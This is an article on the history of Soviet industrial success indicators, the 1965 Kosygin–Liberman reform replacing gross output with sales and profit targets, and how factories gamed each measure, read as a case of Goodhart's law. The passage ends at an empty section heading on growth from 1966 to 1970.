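# The Kosygin–Liberman reform of 1965 and Goodhart's law

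## Gross output targets and the success-indicator problem before 1962

The Kosygin–Liberman reform changed how the Soviet Union ran its state-owned industry. It began in 1965, when the government stopped judging factories mainly by gross output, the total value of what they produced, and began judging them by sales and profit. Alexei Kosygin, the head of government, introduced it. Evsei Liberman, an economist from Kharkov, had published some of its ideas in 1962. Factories and ministries distorted the new measures too, and by the early 1970s much of the reform was gone. Later writers, some of them concerned with artificial intelligence, have read the episode as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical measure stops tracking what it used to track once someone uses it to control behaviour. The old measures had already caused this kind of trouble for decades, and it began with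 how factories received their orders.

### How a factory got its plan

A Soviet enterprise, meaning a factory or similar unit with its own director, accounts and plan, was at the bottom of the planning hierarchy. *Forging Success*, a study of accounting fraud by Soviet managers by the economic historian Mark Harrison (2009), describes how this hierarchy worked. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set priorities. Planners, chiefly at Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, turned these into output quotas for ministries and regions, and the ministries or local authorities divided the quotas among their factories. In 1957 the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, abolished most industrial ministries and gave their work to regional economic councils, but directors still received their plans from above.

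The same hierarchy fixed prices and rationed supplies, so a director who wanted more steel needed an allocation as well as money. Selling was far easier. As Harrison (1998) explains in *Prices, Planners, and Producers*, the state guaranteed each enterprise a market and covered its losses. Industry therefore worked in a sellers' market, where goods were so scarce that buyers accepted whatever they were offered, and dissatisfied customers had little leverage over suppliers.

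Bonuses motivated directors to meet the output plan. A director whose factory fell one percentage point short of its monthly plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 percent, according to figures that Harrison takes from the economist Joseph Berliner's 1957 book on Soviet managers. Other managers shared the gains, so meeting the plan also earned the director their loyalty. Repeated failure could lead to a reprimand or a transfer. A director at 99 percent of the plan near the end of the month therefore had a strong incentive to make up the last point by whatever means were available.

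### Success indicators

Economists know the resulting difficulty by the title of an article by the British economist Alec Nove, *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958). A success indicator is a measure by which superiors judge an enterprise and decide its managers' bonuses. The system was based on the idea that managers served society by obeying the plan, but planners at the centre could not know in detail what every customer needed. They could set physical targets for electricity, coal, oil and steel. But Soviet industry soon made tens of thousands of products, and Harrison points out that only the electric power sector had a nearly uniform output. For the rest, planners needed a common unit to add unlike products together.

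Whatever unit the planners chose measured one attribute of the product and left out the others. A director whose pay depended on that attribute supplied more of it. Factories and their customers still had to agree on sizes and grades, but their orders had to add up to a total that the planners had already fixed. A sensible plan would have calculated the total from the orders.

Nove collected examples of the consequences from Soviet publications over many years. Mills with plans in tonnes rolled steel sheet too thick, because orders for thin sheet put the plan at risk. Glass was too heavy and paper too thick for the same reason. A chemical-equipment factory in Tambov avoided switching to better models because they weighed less. Plans in roubles favoured expensive goods made from expensive materials. In July 1959 *Pravda* printed Khrushchev's examples of both problems. Factories with plans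 in tonnes made chandeliers that were too heavy, and the furniture industry made oversized sofas because they were the easiest way to reach a target in roubles. Transport organisations had plans in tonne-kilometres, the weight of a load multiplied by the distance it travels. They did best by hauling heavy goods a long way, and some lorries made journeys only to add tonne-kilometres.

Another defect of gross output in roubles, which Soviet managers called *val*, was that it included the value of bought-in materials. A factory that added 40 roubles of work to 60 roubles of steel reported an output of 100 roubles. If it switched to steel that cost 90 roubles, it reported 130 for the same work. The steel was also counted twice in the national total, once in the mill's output and again in the factory's. According to a declassified CIA study, growth in this double counting was one reason why official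 Soviet growth rates were too high.

These cases show that the practices existed and that the leadership knew about them, but no number of anecdotes can establish how much of Soviet output was useless. The most famous anecdote, about a giant nail that a factory supposedly made to fulfil its whole plan by weight, comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, not a recorded event. A worker asks who needs such a thing, and the boss replies that this hardly matters, since the plan is fulfilled. In 1957 *Newsweek* ran a milder story as fact, about a factory on the Volga that made only small nails when its target was set by number and only large ones when it was set by weight. It is unclear whether that story began as reporting or as a joke.

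Planners saw the problem and tried to correct it with an assortment plan, which listed the products an enterprise must make and how many of each. It had little force, because planners could not process that much detail and, as Harrison found, rewards depended on the total rouble value of output. In some branches several grades of a product carried a single average price in the plan, so a factory earned the same credit for a poor grade as for a good one, with less effort. Managers rarely admitted to taking advantage of this, but their written complaints to superiors that making the better grade cost them their bonuses were evidence of the same incentive.

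### The ratchet, and lying

Even with a perfect unit of measurement, planners would have had to decide how much output to require. They knew little about a factory's true capacity, so they based each year's target on the previous year's result, a practice economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose a factory can make 120 units and has a plan for 100. A director who makes 120 earns the bonus that year but then faces a plan of about 120, with no spare capacity if the steel arrives late. Making 102 also earns the bonus and keeps 18 units of capacity hidden for the next year. In 1962, Liberman complained about targets set this way.

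Harrison describes the same logic without using the word. Producers could complain that their tasks were impossible, conceal what their plant could do, and deliberately underperform to make the complaint believable. A manager who openly missed the plan gave up that year's bonus to lower planners' future expectations. This worked because planners could not tell whether a shortfall came from idleness, bad luck, a shortage of machines or their own mistake. But a manager who overdid it risked disbelief and then an investigation.

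The other option was to lie by adding fictional goods to a report, a practice Soviet managers called *pripiski* ("add-ons"). This was a crime, and it was risky because customers noticed when goods did not arrive and had to agree to keep quiet. After a secret decree of July 1946, the authorities held 160 trials in nine months. Emigrants interviewed by Western researchers mostly said that small adjustments, such as borrowing a few days' output from the next month, were common and that large inventions were rare.

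The main exception was in agriculture. In December 1958 Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tonnes to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief in the province of Riazan, made extravagant promises. Harrison recounts that the early successes came partly from mass slaughter of livestock, including horses. Officials also counted the same meat repeatedly as it moved between provinces, and recorded future deliveries as if they had already been made. The scandal broke in January 1961. Larionov shot himself, and in May the government set a penalty of up to three years in prison for false accounting.

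### The "unchanged prices of 1926/27"

The best-documented case of producers influencing a success indicator concerns the prices used to value output. A factory can reach a target set in roubles by raising its prices. Inflation was strong when the first Five-Year Plan began in 1928, so the planners valued output at the prices of a fixed year, 1926/27. Harrison used the archives of Gosplan and the statistical office to trace these "unchanged" prices from 1928 to 1950.

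Valuing output at unchanged 1926/27 prices was sound for goods that had existed then, but new goods had no such price, and at first their producers set one. The rule was to use the price at the start of mass production or the average over the first three months, when costs were highest. Costs then fell, but the "unchanged" price stayed. A machine first priced at 500 roubles that later cost 250 to make still counted as 500 roubles of output, so a factory could fill its quota with much less effort by making new products than by making old ones.

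Harrison sets out the effect in a small model. Take an old product, made in a quantity of 1, whose price was 1 in the base year and is now *p*. Add a new product, made in quantity *x*, which came in at price *m* and now sells at *n*. Output at current prices is *p* + *nx*. Output at "unchanged" prices is 1 + *mx*. The ratio of the second to the first is therefore:

(1 + *mx*) / (*p* + *nx*)

With no new products, *x* is zero and the ratio is 1/*p*, which removes inflation as the planners intended. If new products have replaced the old ones and have only just appeared, *m* equals *n* and the ratio approaches 1, so the supposedly constant prices are current prices and include inflation.

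The figures for 1935 fit this closely. Heavy industry, including machine-building, introduced new products quickly, while the light and food industries did not.

| Ministry (people's commissariat), 1935 | Output at "unchanged" prices, billion roubles | Output at current wholesale prices, billion roubles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy industry | 25.1 | 25.6 | 0.98 |
| Light industry | 5.9 | 12.7 | 0.47 |
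| Food industry | 6.6 | 16.5 | 0.40 |

The table alone does not prove bad faith, because a scrupulous manager who followed the pricing rule would also have inflated the figures. But the archives also hold evidence that enterprises took advantage of the rule, including surveys that found arbitrary differences in how they set prices. A 1934 planning document put the "unchanged" prices of new metal products at four to five times import prices or more, compared with about one and a half times for metal products in general. Harrison allows that part of this gap may reflect the higher relative cost of complex goods in a poorer country.

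In 1935 the planners tried to close this loophole by requiring enterprises to scale down the price of each new product, using the ratio between the current and "unchanged" prices of an existing product of similar "composition and quality". But the enterprise chose the existing product. It could pick one it had launched in 1934, whose "1926/27" price already included most of the inflation, and then it hardly had to scale down the new price.

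To stop ministries from using the revision to push prices up, the planners also ruled that it should not normally change any ministry's total output by more than 1 percent. The rule held down the prices of existing goods, and Harrison's samples of matched products show no significant upward drift. But it also protected every price that was already too high, because a large cut would have lowered growth figures that the government had published. In 1937 the commission in charge ordered a cut in the "unchanged" prices of leather footwear, then let the ministry reverse it on the grounds that its output would otherwise shrink too much.

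By 1947 current prices were 25 times the "unchanged" ones in some branches of the light and food industries and equal to them in shipbuilding. Gosplan's head, Nikolai Voznesenskii, moved the plan to current wholesale prices in 1949, with a price index to detect inflation. He lost his post that March and was later executed. From 1953 planners again used "unchanged" prices, now those of 1952.

Harrison does not quite call the whole system a failure. The indicator could be manipulated, but it was still better than the obvious alternative of measuring output without fixed prices. Under fixed prices, a producer who wanted to inflate his figures had to bring out a new product, or something that passed for one, and this took effort. Without them, he could have done it by altering a price list. There is also no direct evidence from before 1950 of the later practice of relaunching old goods with trivial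 changes.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, coined the phrase "Goodhart's law" in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, ten years after the reform and seventeen after Nove's article. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, lists that paper as the first reference to the law. The paper is easiest to find in a reprint, Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. Goodhart originally wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) also quotes this wording.

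Goodhart's law was originally about money. Around 1970 Goodhart and colleagues found a stable relationship in Britain between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, and the Bank of England cited it as one argument for lifting controls on lending. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for the broad measure of money that the Bank preferred, though it held for a narrower one. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that in most developed countries the worst breakdown came in whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. He calls the law a "jocular footnote". His encyclopaedia-style entry *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018) adds that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement.

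Goodhart's law is therefore a retrospective label, and it comes from a setting in which a measure had worked well before anyone used it as a target. Soviet planners designed gross output at "unchanged" prices as a target from the start. Extending the law to Soviet industry is still reasonable, and a specialist has done so. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, calls Soviet production statistics a strong illustration of Goodhart's law, because officials at every level used them to control the people who reported them. Official figures put national output in 1987 at 10.8 times its 1950 level, while the CIA's estimate, for a slightly different measure of output, was 5.8 times.

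Goodhart writes in his entry that authorities that have set a target often want to show that it has been met, and may hold back when they see subordinates manipulating the result. This remark fits the Soviet record better than the famous sentence does. Khrushchev, for example, had publicly endorsed Larionov's promises about meat, and the commission that gave way over leather footwear knew that the prices were too high.

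## Liberman's proposal of 1962 and the rules enacted in 1965

Before he became a professor, Liberman worked in factories around Kharkov for about 15 years, including six as head of planning at a large farm-machinery plant. From the mid-1950s he argued that factories needed a stable, long-term measure of their efficiency, but few people noticed. According to Time's early 1965 cover story *Russia*, Vasily Nemchinov, a senior economist who also wanted reform, persuaded Khrushchev to let *Pravda* print the idea. The article appeared on 9 September 1962.

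### Two binding targets and a stable scale

Liberman (1962), in *Improve Economic Management and Planning*, proposed that planners give an enterprise binding targets only for the quantity of each product and the dates of delivery. The regional economic councils would not pass their other figures on to enterprises. Each enterprise would write the rest of its own plan, including its workforce, wages, costs, investment and new technology.

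Liberman acknowledged that factories habitually offered plans far below what they could do. He proposed to pay them by a rule that did not depend on the previous year's result. For each branch of industry, the central authorities would issue a scale that set the bonus money for each level of profitability, meaning profit as a percentage of the enterprise's fixed and working capital, and would keep that scale unchanged for years.

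*The Liberman Proposals and Their Impact* (Wadley, 1967) reproduces a sample scale that Liberman worked out from five years of data on 23 machine-building plants.

| Profitability, percent of capital | Reward at the bottom of the band, percent of capital | Share kept of profit above the bottom of the band, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | none | 42 |
| 5.1–10 | 2.1 | 18 |
| 10.1–20 | 3.0 | 9 |
| 20.1–30 | 3.9 | 5 |
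| 30.1–45 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 45.1–60 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 60–100 | 5.3 | 2 |

If a plant with 1,000 roubles of capital earned 51 roubles, it would keep 21 and the state would take 30. If it earned 100, it would keep the 21 plus 18 percent of the extra 49, or just under 30 in total. The plant's share falls steeply because Liberman wanted most of any extra profit to go to the state. This left a weak incentive for plants that were already doing well, since at a profit of 600 roubles the plant would keep only 53.

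Liberman expected the scale to end the ratchet effect. A plant that raised its profit from 51 roubles to 100 would collect the larger reward every year that it held the new level, without having to improve again. Planners argued that the old method treated all factories equally because each plan allowed for the individual factory's circumstances. Liberman replied that plans based on past results favoured those who worked badly. "Is it not simpler to try to obtain a 'good' plan?" he asked. He thought it less dangerous to ignore a few real differences between factories than to shelter poor management.

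A further rule discouraged directors from planning too low. As Wadley explains it, the enterprise would write its expected profitability into its own plan. Its rate of reward would depend on the planned figure if it earned more than planned, and on the actual figure if it earned less, so a low plan brought no advantage. Taken literally, however, the rule did not penalize planning too high, and a cautious director might have inflated the forecast.

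New products cost more to make at first and so reduced profitability. Liberman's scale therefore raised the reward for enterprises with many new products in their plans and cut it slightly for those that kept making old ones. He also wanted the initial price of a better product to cover its maker's extra costs. But central authorities would still control prices, finance, the budget and large investments. Liberman denied that he was offering a "panacea".

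### The objections

The article started a debate among economists and officials. Arseny Zverev, a former finance minister, rejected the scheme. He objected partly on doctrinal grounds, because in Marxist theory only labour creates profit, and a reward calculated on capital implied that capital creates it too. He also asked how planners could set a factory's output if, as Liberman maintained, they did not know its capacity. He believed the planners knew capacities well enough and meant the question as a defence of them, but it exposed a gap in the proposal. Output targets would still come from above, so a factory that showed its strength through high profits could still receive a heavier target the next year, whatever happened to the scale.

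Several other critics, among them the economist Kirill Plotnikov, thought Liberman had wrongly assumed that what one enterprise could do, all could do at once. One factory could spend its profits on new machines or higher pay. If every factory did so, there might not be enough machines to buy, or enough consumer goods to match the wages. Liberman had tried to answer this objection in advance by leaving the main financial controls and the large investments at the centre. But his proposal would have let each factory plan its own wages, which weakened that answer.

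I. Kasitskii, who worked for a council of scientific and technical societies, saw how managers could game the new measure. Profitability was the ratio of profit to capital, so a manager could raise it by reducing capital as well as by increasing profit. Kasitskii accepted that reducing capital would be useful where a factory was hoarding materials, but he feared that managers would also put off buying new machinery, which would lead to stagnation. Liberman's article had presented the same pressure as a benefit, since factories would stop ordering equipment thoughtlessly at the state's expense. Both effects were plausible, and which was stronger would depend on how generously the scale rewarded new products.

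B. Sukharevskii, of the State Committee on Labour and Wages, raised the objection that mattered most for the later law. He liked profitability as an index, but he pointed out that a factory with high profitability could draw large bonuses year after year without improving. He wanted bonuses to depend on improvement over the level already achieved, which was close to the method Liberman was trying to abolish. Rewarding growth gives every director a reason to improve slowly and gives a windfall to any factory that starts from a poor year, just as rewarding the level of profitability gives one to any factory with good machines or a favourable price list.

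Wadley's own criticism is that profit was a poor guide to demand when planners set the prices. In a market, a high profit usually means that buyers want more of a product than they are getting. Soviet planners fixed prices for long periods and for their own purposes, so a high profit might mean only that they had set a high price. Liberman's scale could still reward a factory for cutting its costs, but it was no guide to what the factory should make. The objection is strong and applies equally to the law of 1965.

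Nemchinov tried to bring the two sides together. He argued for a charge on the capital that enterprises had until then received free, and in 1964 he suggested that factories bid for state orders by offering terms on price, quality and delivery.

### The clothing trials

Meanwhile, by the start of 1964, shops held more than 500 million roubles' worth of unsaleable ready-made clothing, according to Soviet trade press figures cited by Germain (1965) in *Soviet Management Reform*. (Germain was a pen name of the Marxist economist Ernest Mandel.) That year, as an experiment, Khrushchev allowed two clothing firms, Bolshevichka in Moscow and Mayak in Gorky, to take orders directly from 22 shops.

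The regional council set each firm a target for the total value of its sales. The firm chose styles and sizes in agreement with the shops, and prices could be slightly above or below the official average. The shops' bonuses also depended on sales and profit, so their buyers had a reason to refuse clothes that would not sell.

Within six months, Time reported, profits had risen sharply and the firms' goods were passing through the shops about three weeks faster. Bolshevichka's director said that average monthly pay had risen from the equivalent of $94 to $110. According to Germain's summary of the assistant director's account, the firm's average selling price fell in the first four months because it was making more cheap garments and fewer expensive ones. A rouble target had pushed the furniture industry towards oversized sofas, but a similar target did not have that effect here because customers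 could refuse the goods.

*The Wings of an Experiment*, an article of the time, described Soviet comment on the trials as "almost entirely positive", but the evidence was thin. The published results came largely from the firms' own managers, and Bolshevichka received a stream of party dignitaries who came to see a success. Germain also thought that low wages explained part of the unsold stock, a problem that changing the indicator would not solve. The more serious limitation was that clothing had largely stopped being a sellers' market. A trial there could show that a sales indicator worked when buyers had a choice, but steel users and machine builders seldom had that choice.

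After Khrushchev's fall in October 1964 the new government extended the method to 400 clothing and shoe firms and 78 of their suppliers.

### Kosygin's speech

In September 1965 Kosygin presented the reform to the Central Committee of the Communist Party. In *On Improving Industrial Management*, Kosygin (1965) argued that the gross output target gave factories no reason to make what people needed and often held back quality and variety. He proposed to replace it with a target for the value of goods sold. A factory that made poor goods would then have trouble selling them and would miss the plan it would have fulfilled under the old rules.

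That reasoning works only if customers can refuse to buy. Kosygin did not discuss what would happen where they could not. He did say that sales alone were not enough, because the economy needed particular products, and that planners would therefore keep an assortment plan for the most important ones.

Kosygin cited the clothing, footwear and textile trials as evidence, and gave more detail on five road-haulage organisations in Moscow and Leningrad. About half of all lorry journeys in the country were empty. Given fewer targets and more control over their profits, the five organisations cut empty running by 15 percent between May and August 1965 and more than doubled their profits. They also sold surplus lorries and cut surplus staff. Kosygin admitted that other hauliers would not all improve at the same rate.

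Kosygin kept many more targets than Liberman had proposed. An enterprise would receive figures from above for sales, the main assortment, the wage fund, total profit and profitability, and payments to and from the state budget. It would also receive assignments for centrally funded investment, new technology and supplies. Of the four labour targets, only the wage fund remained. Kosygin explained that this control had to stay until the country produced enough consumer goods to match what people could spend, which was essentially the critics' argument from 1962.

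The CIA's *Reform of Soviet Industrial Management* (June 1966) reported that the number of assignments had fallen from 30 or 40 to about ten.

| Subject | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Value of output | Gross value of output | Total value of sales |
| Costs and profit | Cost per unit of output | Total profit; profitability |
| Main products | Physical volume | Physical volume |
| Wages | Total wages paid | Total wages paid |
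| Labour | Productivity; number of workers by grade and type | None |
| Delivery | Delivery schedules | None listed |
| Supplies | Amounts and sources of materials and equipment | Amounts and sources of materials and equipment |
| Investment | New investment in fixed capital | Major investment in fixed capital |
| Technology | New production processes | New production processes |
| Payments to the budget | Profits tax; depreciation | Capital charge; repayment of investment credits; part of depreciation |
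| Minor assignments | 20 to 30 detailed targets | None |

Most of the reduction came from the last row. Planners still decided what a factory's main products were, how many of them it made, and where its materials came from.

### How the bonus money worked

Before the reform, factories paid nearly all bonuses out of the wage fund, and about half of industrial enterprises had no fund of their own financed from profits. The new law created a material incentive fund at each enterprise, financed from its profit. Provisional instructions in February 1966 set out the details.

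Three quantities fixed the size of the fund: the enterprise's wage bill, the growth in its sales or profit, and its planned profitability. In simplified form:

fund = *W* × (*a* × *g* + *b* × *r*)

Here *W* is the wage bill, *g* is the planned percentage growth in sales (or in profit), and *r* is planned profitability. The authorities set the rates *a* and *b*, known as norms, for each branch and promised to keep them for several years. As an invented example, let *a* be 0.5 percent of the wage bill for each point of growth, and *b* 0.2 percent for each point of profitability. A factory with a wage bill of 1 million roubles, planned growth of 6 percent and profitability of 20 percent would have a fund of 30,000 plus 40,000, or 70,000 roubles.

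The fund grew further if the factory made a larger share of new goods or earned more from higher prices for better quality. Results above the plan added money at a lower rate than planned results, which gave directors a reason to accept a demanding plan at the start. The government had been testing this idea at 85 enterprises since April 1964.

According to the CIA, even when a bonus fund existed on paper, a manager could receive a bonus only by meeting the targets for sales, profit, profitability and volume of output and staying within the wage limit. The enterprise also had to have paid its capital charge and the interest on its short-term loans. Workers and staff could receive bonuses during the year and a year-end lump sum that took account of length of service.

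The capital charge was the clearest change from the past. Kosygin said that because the state had provided capital free, some enterprises bought equipment they had no use for, simply to spend their allocation. Each enterprise would now pay the state a yearly percentage of the value of its fixed and working capital. The instructions called for 6 percent, though less profitable enterprises paid as little as 3 percent in early 1966. At the full rate, an idle machine worth 10,000 roubles cost the factory 600 roubles of profit a year. New plant was exempt until the end of the period planned for bringing it to full capacity.

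A separate production development fund paid for modernisation that the factory chose itself. It combined part of the profit with part of the depreciation allowances that had previously gone to the state. Kosygin expected these funds to reach about 4 billion roubles in 1967, compared with the 720 million that industry had spent for similar purposes in 1964 from enterprise funds and bank credit. But a director who wanted to buy a machine with this money still had to enter the purchase in the plan and obtain the machine through the central supply system.

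### Where the law departed from Liberman

Kosygin adopted Liberman's emphasis on profit, the bonus fund financed from it, and the promise of norms that would last for years. The capital charge came from other reformers, including Nemchinov. Kosygin left out competitive bidding for orders, as the CIA's *Kosygin's Proposals for Reorganizing Soviet Economic Management* (1965) noted, and accepted neither of the main schemes for more rational prices. A new committee would revise wholesale prices, but on the principle that they should cover costs and give each normally run enterprise a profit.

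Liberman proposed leaving wages and the use of profits largely to the factory, but the law kept a ceiling on wages and central control over major investment. His binding delivery dates do not appear in the CIA's 1966 list, although its earlier report expected planners to keep issuing delivery schedules. In Liberman's design, the factory forecast its own profitability as a position on a published scale. Under the new rules, superiors assigned targets for both profit and profitability, and managers lost their bonuses if they missed either. Directors therefore had good reason to bargain for low targets.

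The most important change was the reward for growth. Liberman's *Economic Methods and the Effectiveness of Production* (English edition 1972) describes the enacted rule without complaint. Payments into the fund depended on fulfilling the plan for increased sales or profit, as well as on planned profitability, provided that the factory also delivered its main products in the prescribed mix. Profit growth replaced sales growth where the authorities did not want a factory to sell more. Liberman praised the sales indicator for putting production under customers' control.

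But the growth term brought back the comparison with last year that Liberman's scale had removed. Under the invented norms above, a second factory with the same wage bill and the same 20 percent profitability, but no growth because it was already working at full capacity, would have a fund of 40,000 roubles instead of 70,000. On his scale, two factories with equal capital and equal profitability would have received the same. A director who could raise sales by 12 percent at once was now better off planning 6 percent this year and saving the rest for the next.

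## What factories and ministries did under the new targets, 1966 to 1971

The new rules reached Soviet industry in stages. In November 1965 the government set up a commission within Gosplan to organise the transfer. Nealy (2022), in *Making Socialism Work*, a history of a Soviet chemical plant in these years, found that the commission at first meant to convert up to 30 enterprises on 1 January 1966 and to have started converting every enterprise in the country by the third quarter. By early 1966 it had settled for converting them over several years.

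The commission carefully chose a first group of 43 enterprises from 17 ministries. It turned away a Moscow rubber factory because the factory's 1966 plan showed labour productivity and profitability falling. Another Moscow plant had to wait because it had not yet planned its output and costs. According to the CIA, a factory also had to earn enough profit to cover the new capital charge, its bonuses and the interest on its loans. Nealy reproduces official figures for what followed.

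| Converted enterprises | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 704 | 7,248 | 26,850 |
| Share of all enterprises, percent | 1.5 | 15 | 54 |
| Share of industrial output, percent | 8 | 37 | 72 |
| Share of industrial workforce, percent | 8 | 32 | 71 |
| Share of industrial profit, percent | 16 | 50 | 81 |

The plants that switched to the new rules in 1966 earned twice as much profit for their output as industry as a whole. By 1968 the plants still under the old rules made 28 percent of industry's output but only 19 percent of its profit. The reform may have caused part of that gap, but the commission had started with the most profitable plants.

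### The first year's profits

In 1966 profits at the converted enterprises were almost 25 percent higher than in 1965, according to Fedorenko's *Initial Results, Problems of Raising Efficiency* (1967). Fedorenko supported the reform but did not think the figure proved much. Only the most efficient enterprises had converted so far, so comparing them with the rest was misleading. No one had figures showing how fast the same plants' profits had been growing before 1965. Some of the gains could also happen only once, as when a factory sold surplus stock or used up hoarded materials.

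Fedorenko looked instead at individual factories, whose accounts differed widely. A knitwear factory at Kosino attributed 69 percent of its extra profit to lower costs and 28 percent to higher sales, while four machine-tool plants attributed 86 percent of theirs to higher sales. At a group of engineering plants that converted in July, higher sales explained less than a quarter of the increase, mainly because the plants could not get the metal and parts to make more. A factory's response to the new targets therefore depended partly on what the supply system sent it.

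Counting capital did reveal some waste. At the Shchekino chemical plant, the subject of Nealy's study, planned profitability was 17 percent when measured against the cost of output, as the old rules required, but no more than 6.3 percent when measured against capital. Much of the difference arose because a chemical plant needs a lot of equipment. But the plant's chief economist, Vera Slepykh, also reported that only half of its fixed assets were making goods for sale, and concluded that it would have to try to sell the surplus.

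### Payrolls and idle machines

The rules for calculating the funds worked against some of these improvements. The material incentive fund and the funds for housing and social facilities were percentages of the wage bill. If a factory shed workers, its profitability rose, which raised the percentage, but the percentage then applied to a smaller wage bill.

The invented factory from the account of the bonus rules has a wage bill of 1 million roubles and a bonus fund of 70,000. Suppose it also has 5 million roubles of capital and earns 1 million in profit. If it dismisses a tenth of its workers without losing any output, it saves 100,000 roubles a year. Its profitability rises from 20 to 22 percent, but its bonus fund falls to 66,600 roubles. The remaining workers each get slightly more, because fewer people share the money, so the rule still left some reason to cut staff.

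Fedorenko believed that this was delaying dismissals and encouraging factories to overstate the wages they would need. The evidence suggests that it slowed progress but did not reverse it. Employment at the converted plants was 0.8 percent below plan, which had not happened for many years, and a few plants cut their workforce. Many of the workers they released went to factories still under the old rules.

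The production development fund had a similar flaw, since it was a percentage of the factory's fixed capital. A director who sold an idle machine raised the factory's profitability but shrank the base for the fund. The first 43 plants sold equipment worth just 0.1 percent of their fixed capital. According to Fedorenko, sales were also low because few machines were completely useless, and factories kept half-idle ones to make their own tools and spare parts, which they could not rely on anyone else to supply. The CIA heard of one plant that wanted to sell equipment but found no buyer because the State Bank would not lend money for the purchase.

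A factory could also protect its profitability ratio by not investing, as Kasitskii had pointed out in 1962. Fedorenko gave the case of an enterprise earning 15 percent on its capital. A new project that returned 14 percent would lower its average, even though the project was well worth having. A very unprofitable enterprise could raise its average with a poor project that returned only 4 percent.

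Using several measures at once did not solve this, because they could conflict. In the first quarter of 1966 one of the 43 plants improved the quality of its goods without getting a higher price for them. Its profitability fell, but it still paid substantial bonuses because its sales had risen sharply. The CIA took this as evidence that the system put too little weight on efficiency. But the sales target could equally have been making up for a fault in the profit target, since the plant had made a useful improvement that lowered its profitability. Fedorenko described the opposite problem at enterprises where higher prices had raised sales but not profits. The rules entitled these enterprises to large bonus funds, but they often had no profit to pay for the bonuses.

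Even committed supporters thought the scheme was too complicated. Birman (1967), in *Profit Today*, defended profit as the best single measure of a factory's work, but admitted that two plants doing equal work could receive very different bonus funds. He also wrote that enterprises often had no more reason than before to reveal their spare capacity when they drew up their plans. Ending that concealment had been the main purpose of Liberman's scale. Birman wanted to give each factory a simple share of its profit, regardless of whether the profit was planned or how much it had grown since the year before.

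### Dearer cloth and unsold coats

Sales and profit were also flawed targets, whatever the bonus formula. In an invented example, a clothing factory can make the same garment from cloth that costs 6 roubles or cloth that costs 12. Either way, it does 4 roubles' worth of cutting and sewing, and the planners set the price at cost plus 10 percent.

| Roubles per garment | Cheap cloth, sold | Dear cloth, sold | Dear cloth, unsold |
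|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Processing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Price | 11 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Gross output | 11 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Sales | 11 | 17.6 | 0 |
| Profit | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |

If customers take whatever the factory makes, using more expensive cloth raises gross output, sales and profit. It also raises profitability, unless the more expensive cloth requires at least 60 percent more capital per garment. The factory has done no extra work, and its customers may have preferred the cheaper garment. Replacing gross output with sales and profit doesn't change the incentive in this case, because all three rise with the cost of the materials.

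The reform did improve matters in one respect, shown in the last column, because a coat that nobody bought no longer counted towards the plan. As one would expect, Fedorenko noticed sales of surplus finished goods in the first year.

Birman went further and argued that a sale proved a product was useful. In this view, goods that a customer had accepted and paid for were obviously needed, and if they were not in the planned assortment, the plan was at fault. The argument works well for a shop that can choose between suppliers, but poorly for a machine-builder allocated steel from a single mill. In a sellers' market, the buyer pays for the wrong steel because the alternative is no steel, and the mill records a sale and a profit.

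It is hard to say how many directors moved towards more expensive or more profitable goods. Garvy (1977), in *The Reform Ten Years Later*, notes that a director could raise profits by favouring the saleable goods with the largest margins, but does not measure how often this happened. The assortment plan limited the practice for a factory's main products. It also left planners with a dilemma, which the CIA had described in June 1966. Strong rewards for profit would lead factories to neglect the unprofitable items in their plans, but if the rewards were weak, factories would make the planned items and stop trying to be efficient.

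Birman thought planners could solve this by setting prices that allowed a bigger profit on cheap goods than on expensive ones. In the garment example, a profit of 2 roubles on the cheap version would be enough to make it the more profitable of the two, though the expensive version would still add more to sales. But someone would have had to get such margins right across all of industry. The government had accepted that it could not plan every product centrally, but it still tried to set all their prices. Fedorenko pointed out that Gosplan's price committee was already fixing the prices of hundreds of thousands of products, often down to the individual grade, and then leaving them unchanged for years.

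### The price revision of 1967

The government revised wholesale prices in 1967 on the cost-plus-profit principle that Kosygin had announced. Baydakov and Mau (2026) report in *Three attempts at market reform of the Soviet economy* that prices of fuel, raw materials and machinery rose significantly, but that Kosygin refused to change retail prices.

The price revision corrected a fault in the old prices. Birman wrote that mines and timber enterprises had shown far less profit under them than their work justified, so profit was a poor measure of how well they were run. But the new prices were still based on costs rather than demand, so Wadley's objection to profit as a guide to what factories should make still applied.

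New products continued to receive special pricing. The head of the price committee had announced in early 1966 that "technically progressive" goods would have high prices relative to their costs, and that these prices would fall after a fixed period. This policy was meant to make innovation profitable, but it also gave factories a reason to present a small change as a new product, much as the "unchanged" prices of 1926/27 had done in the 1930s.

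The CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* (1980) found signs of this in the national statistics. Official figures showed industry missing its annual growth target in only four of the twenty years from 1960 to 1979, but output of a sample of nine key products fell short of the plan more than 46 percent of the time. The CIA attributed the discrepancy mainly to the pricing of new products, which let hidden inflation pass as growth, and to a lesser extent to double counting. Gross output was no longer a factory's main target after the reform, but the statistical office still used it to measure industry's growth.

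### Growth from 1966 to 1970

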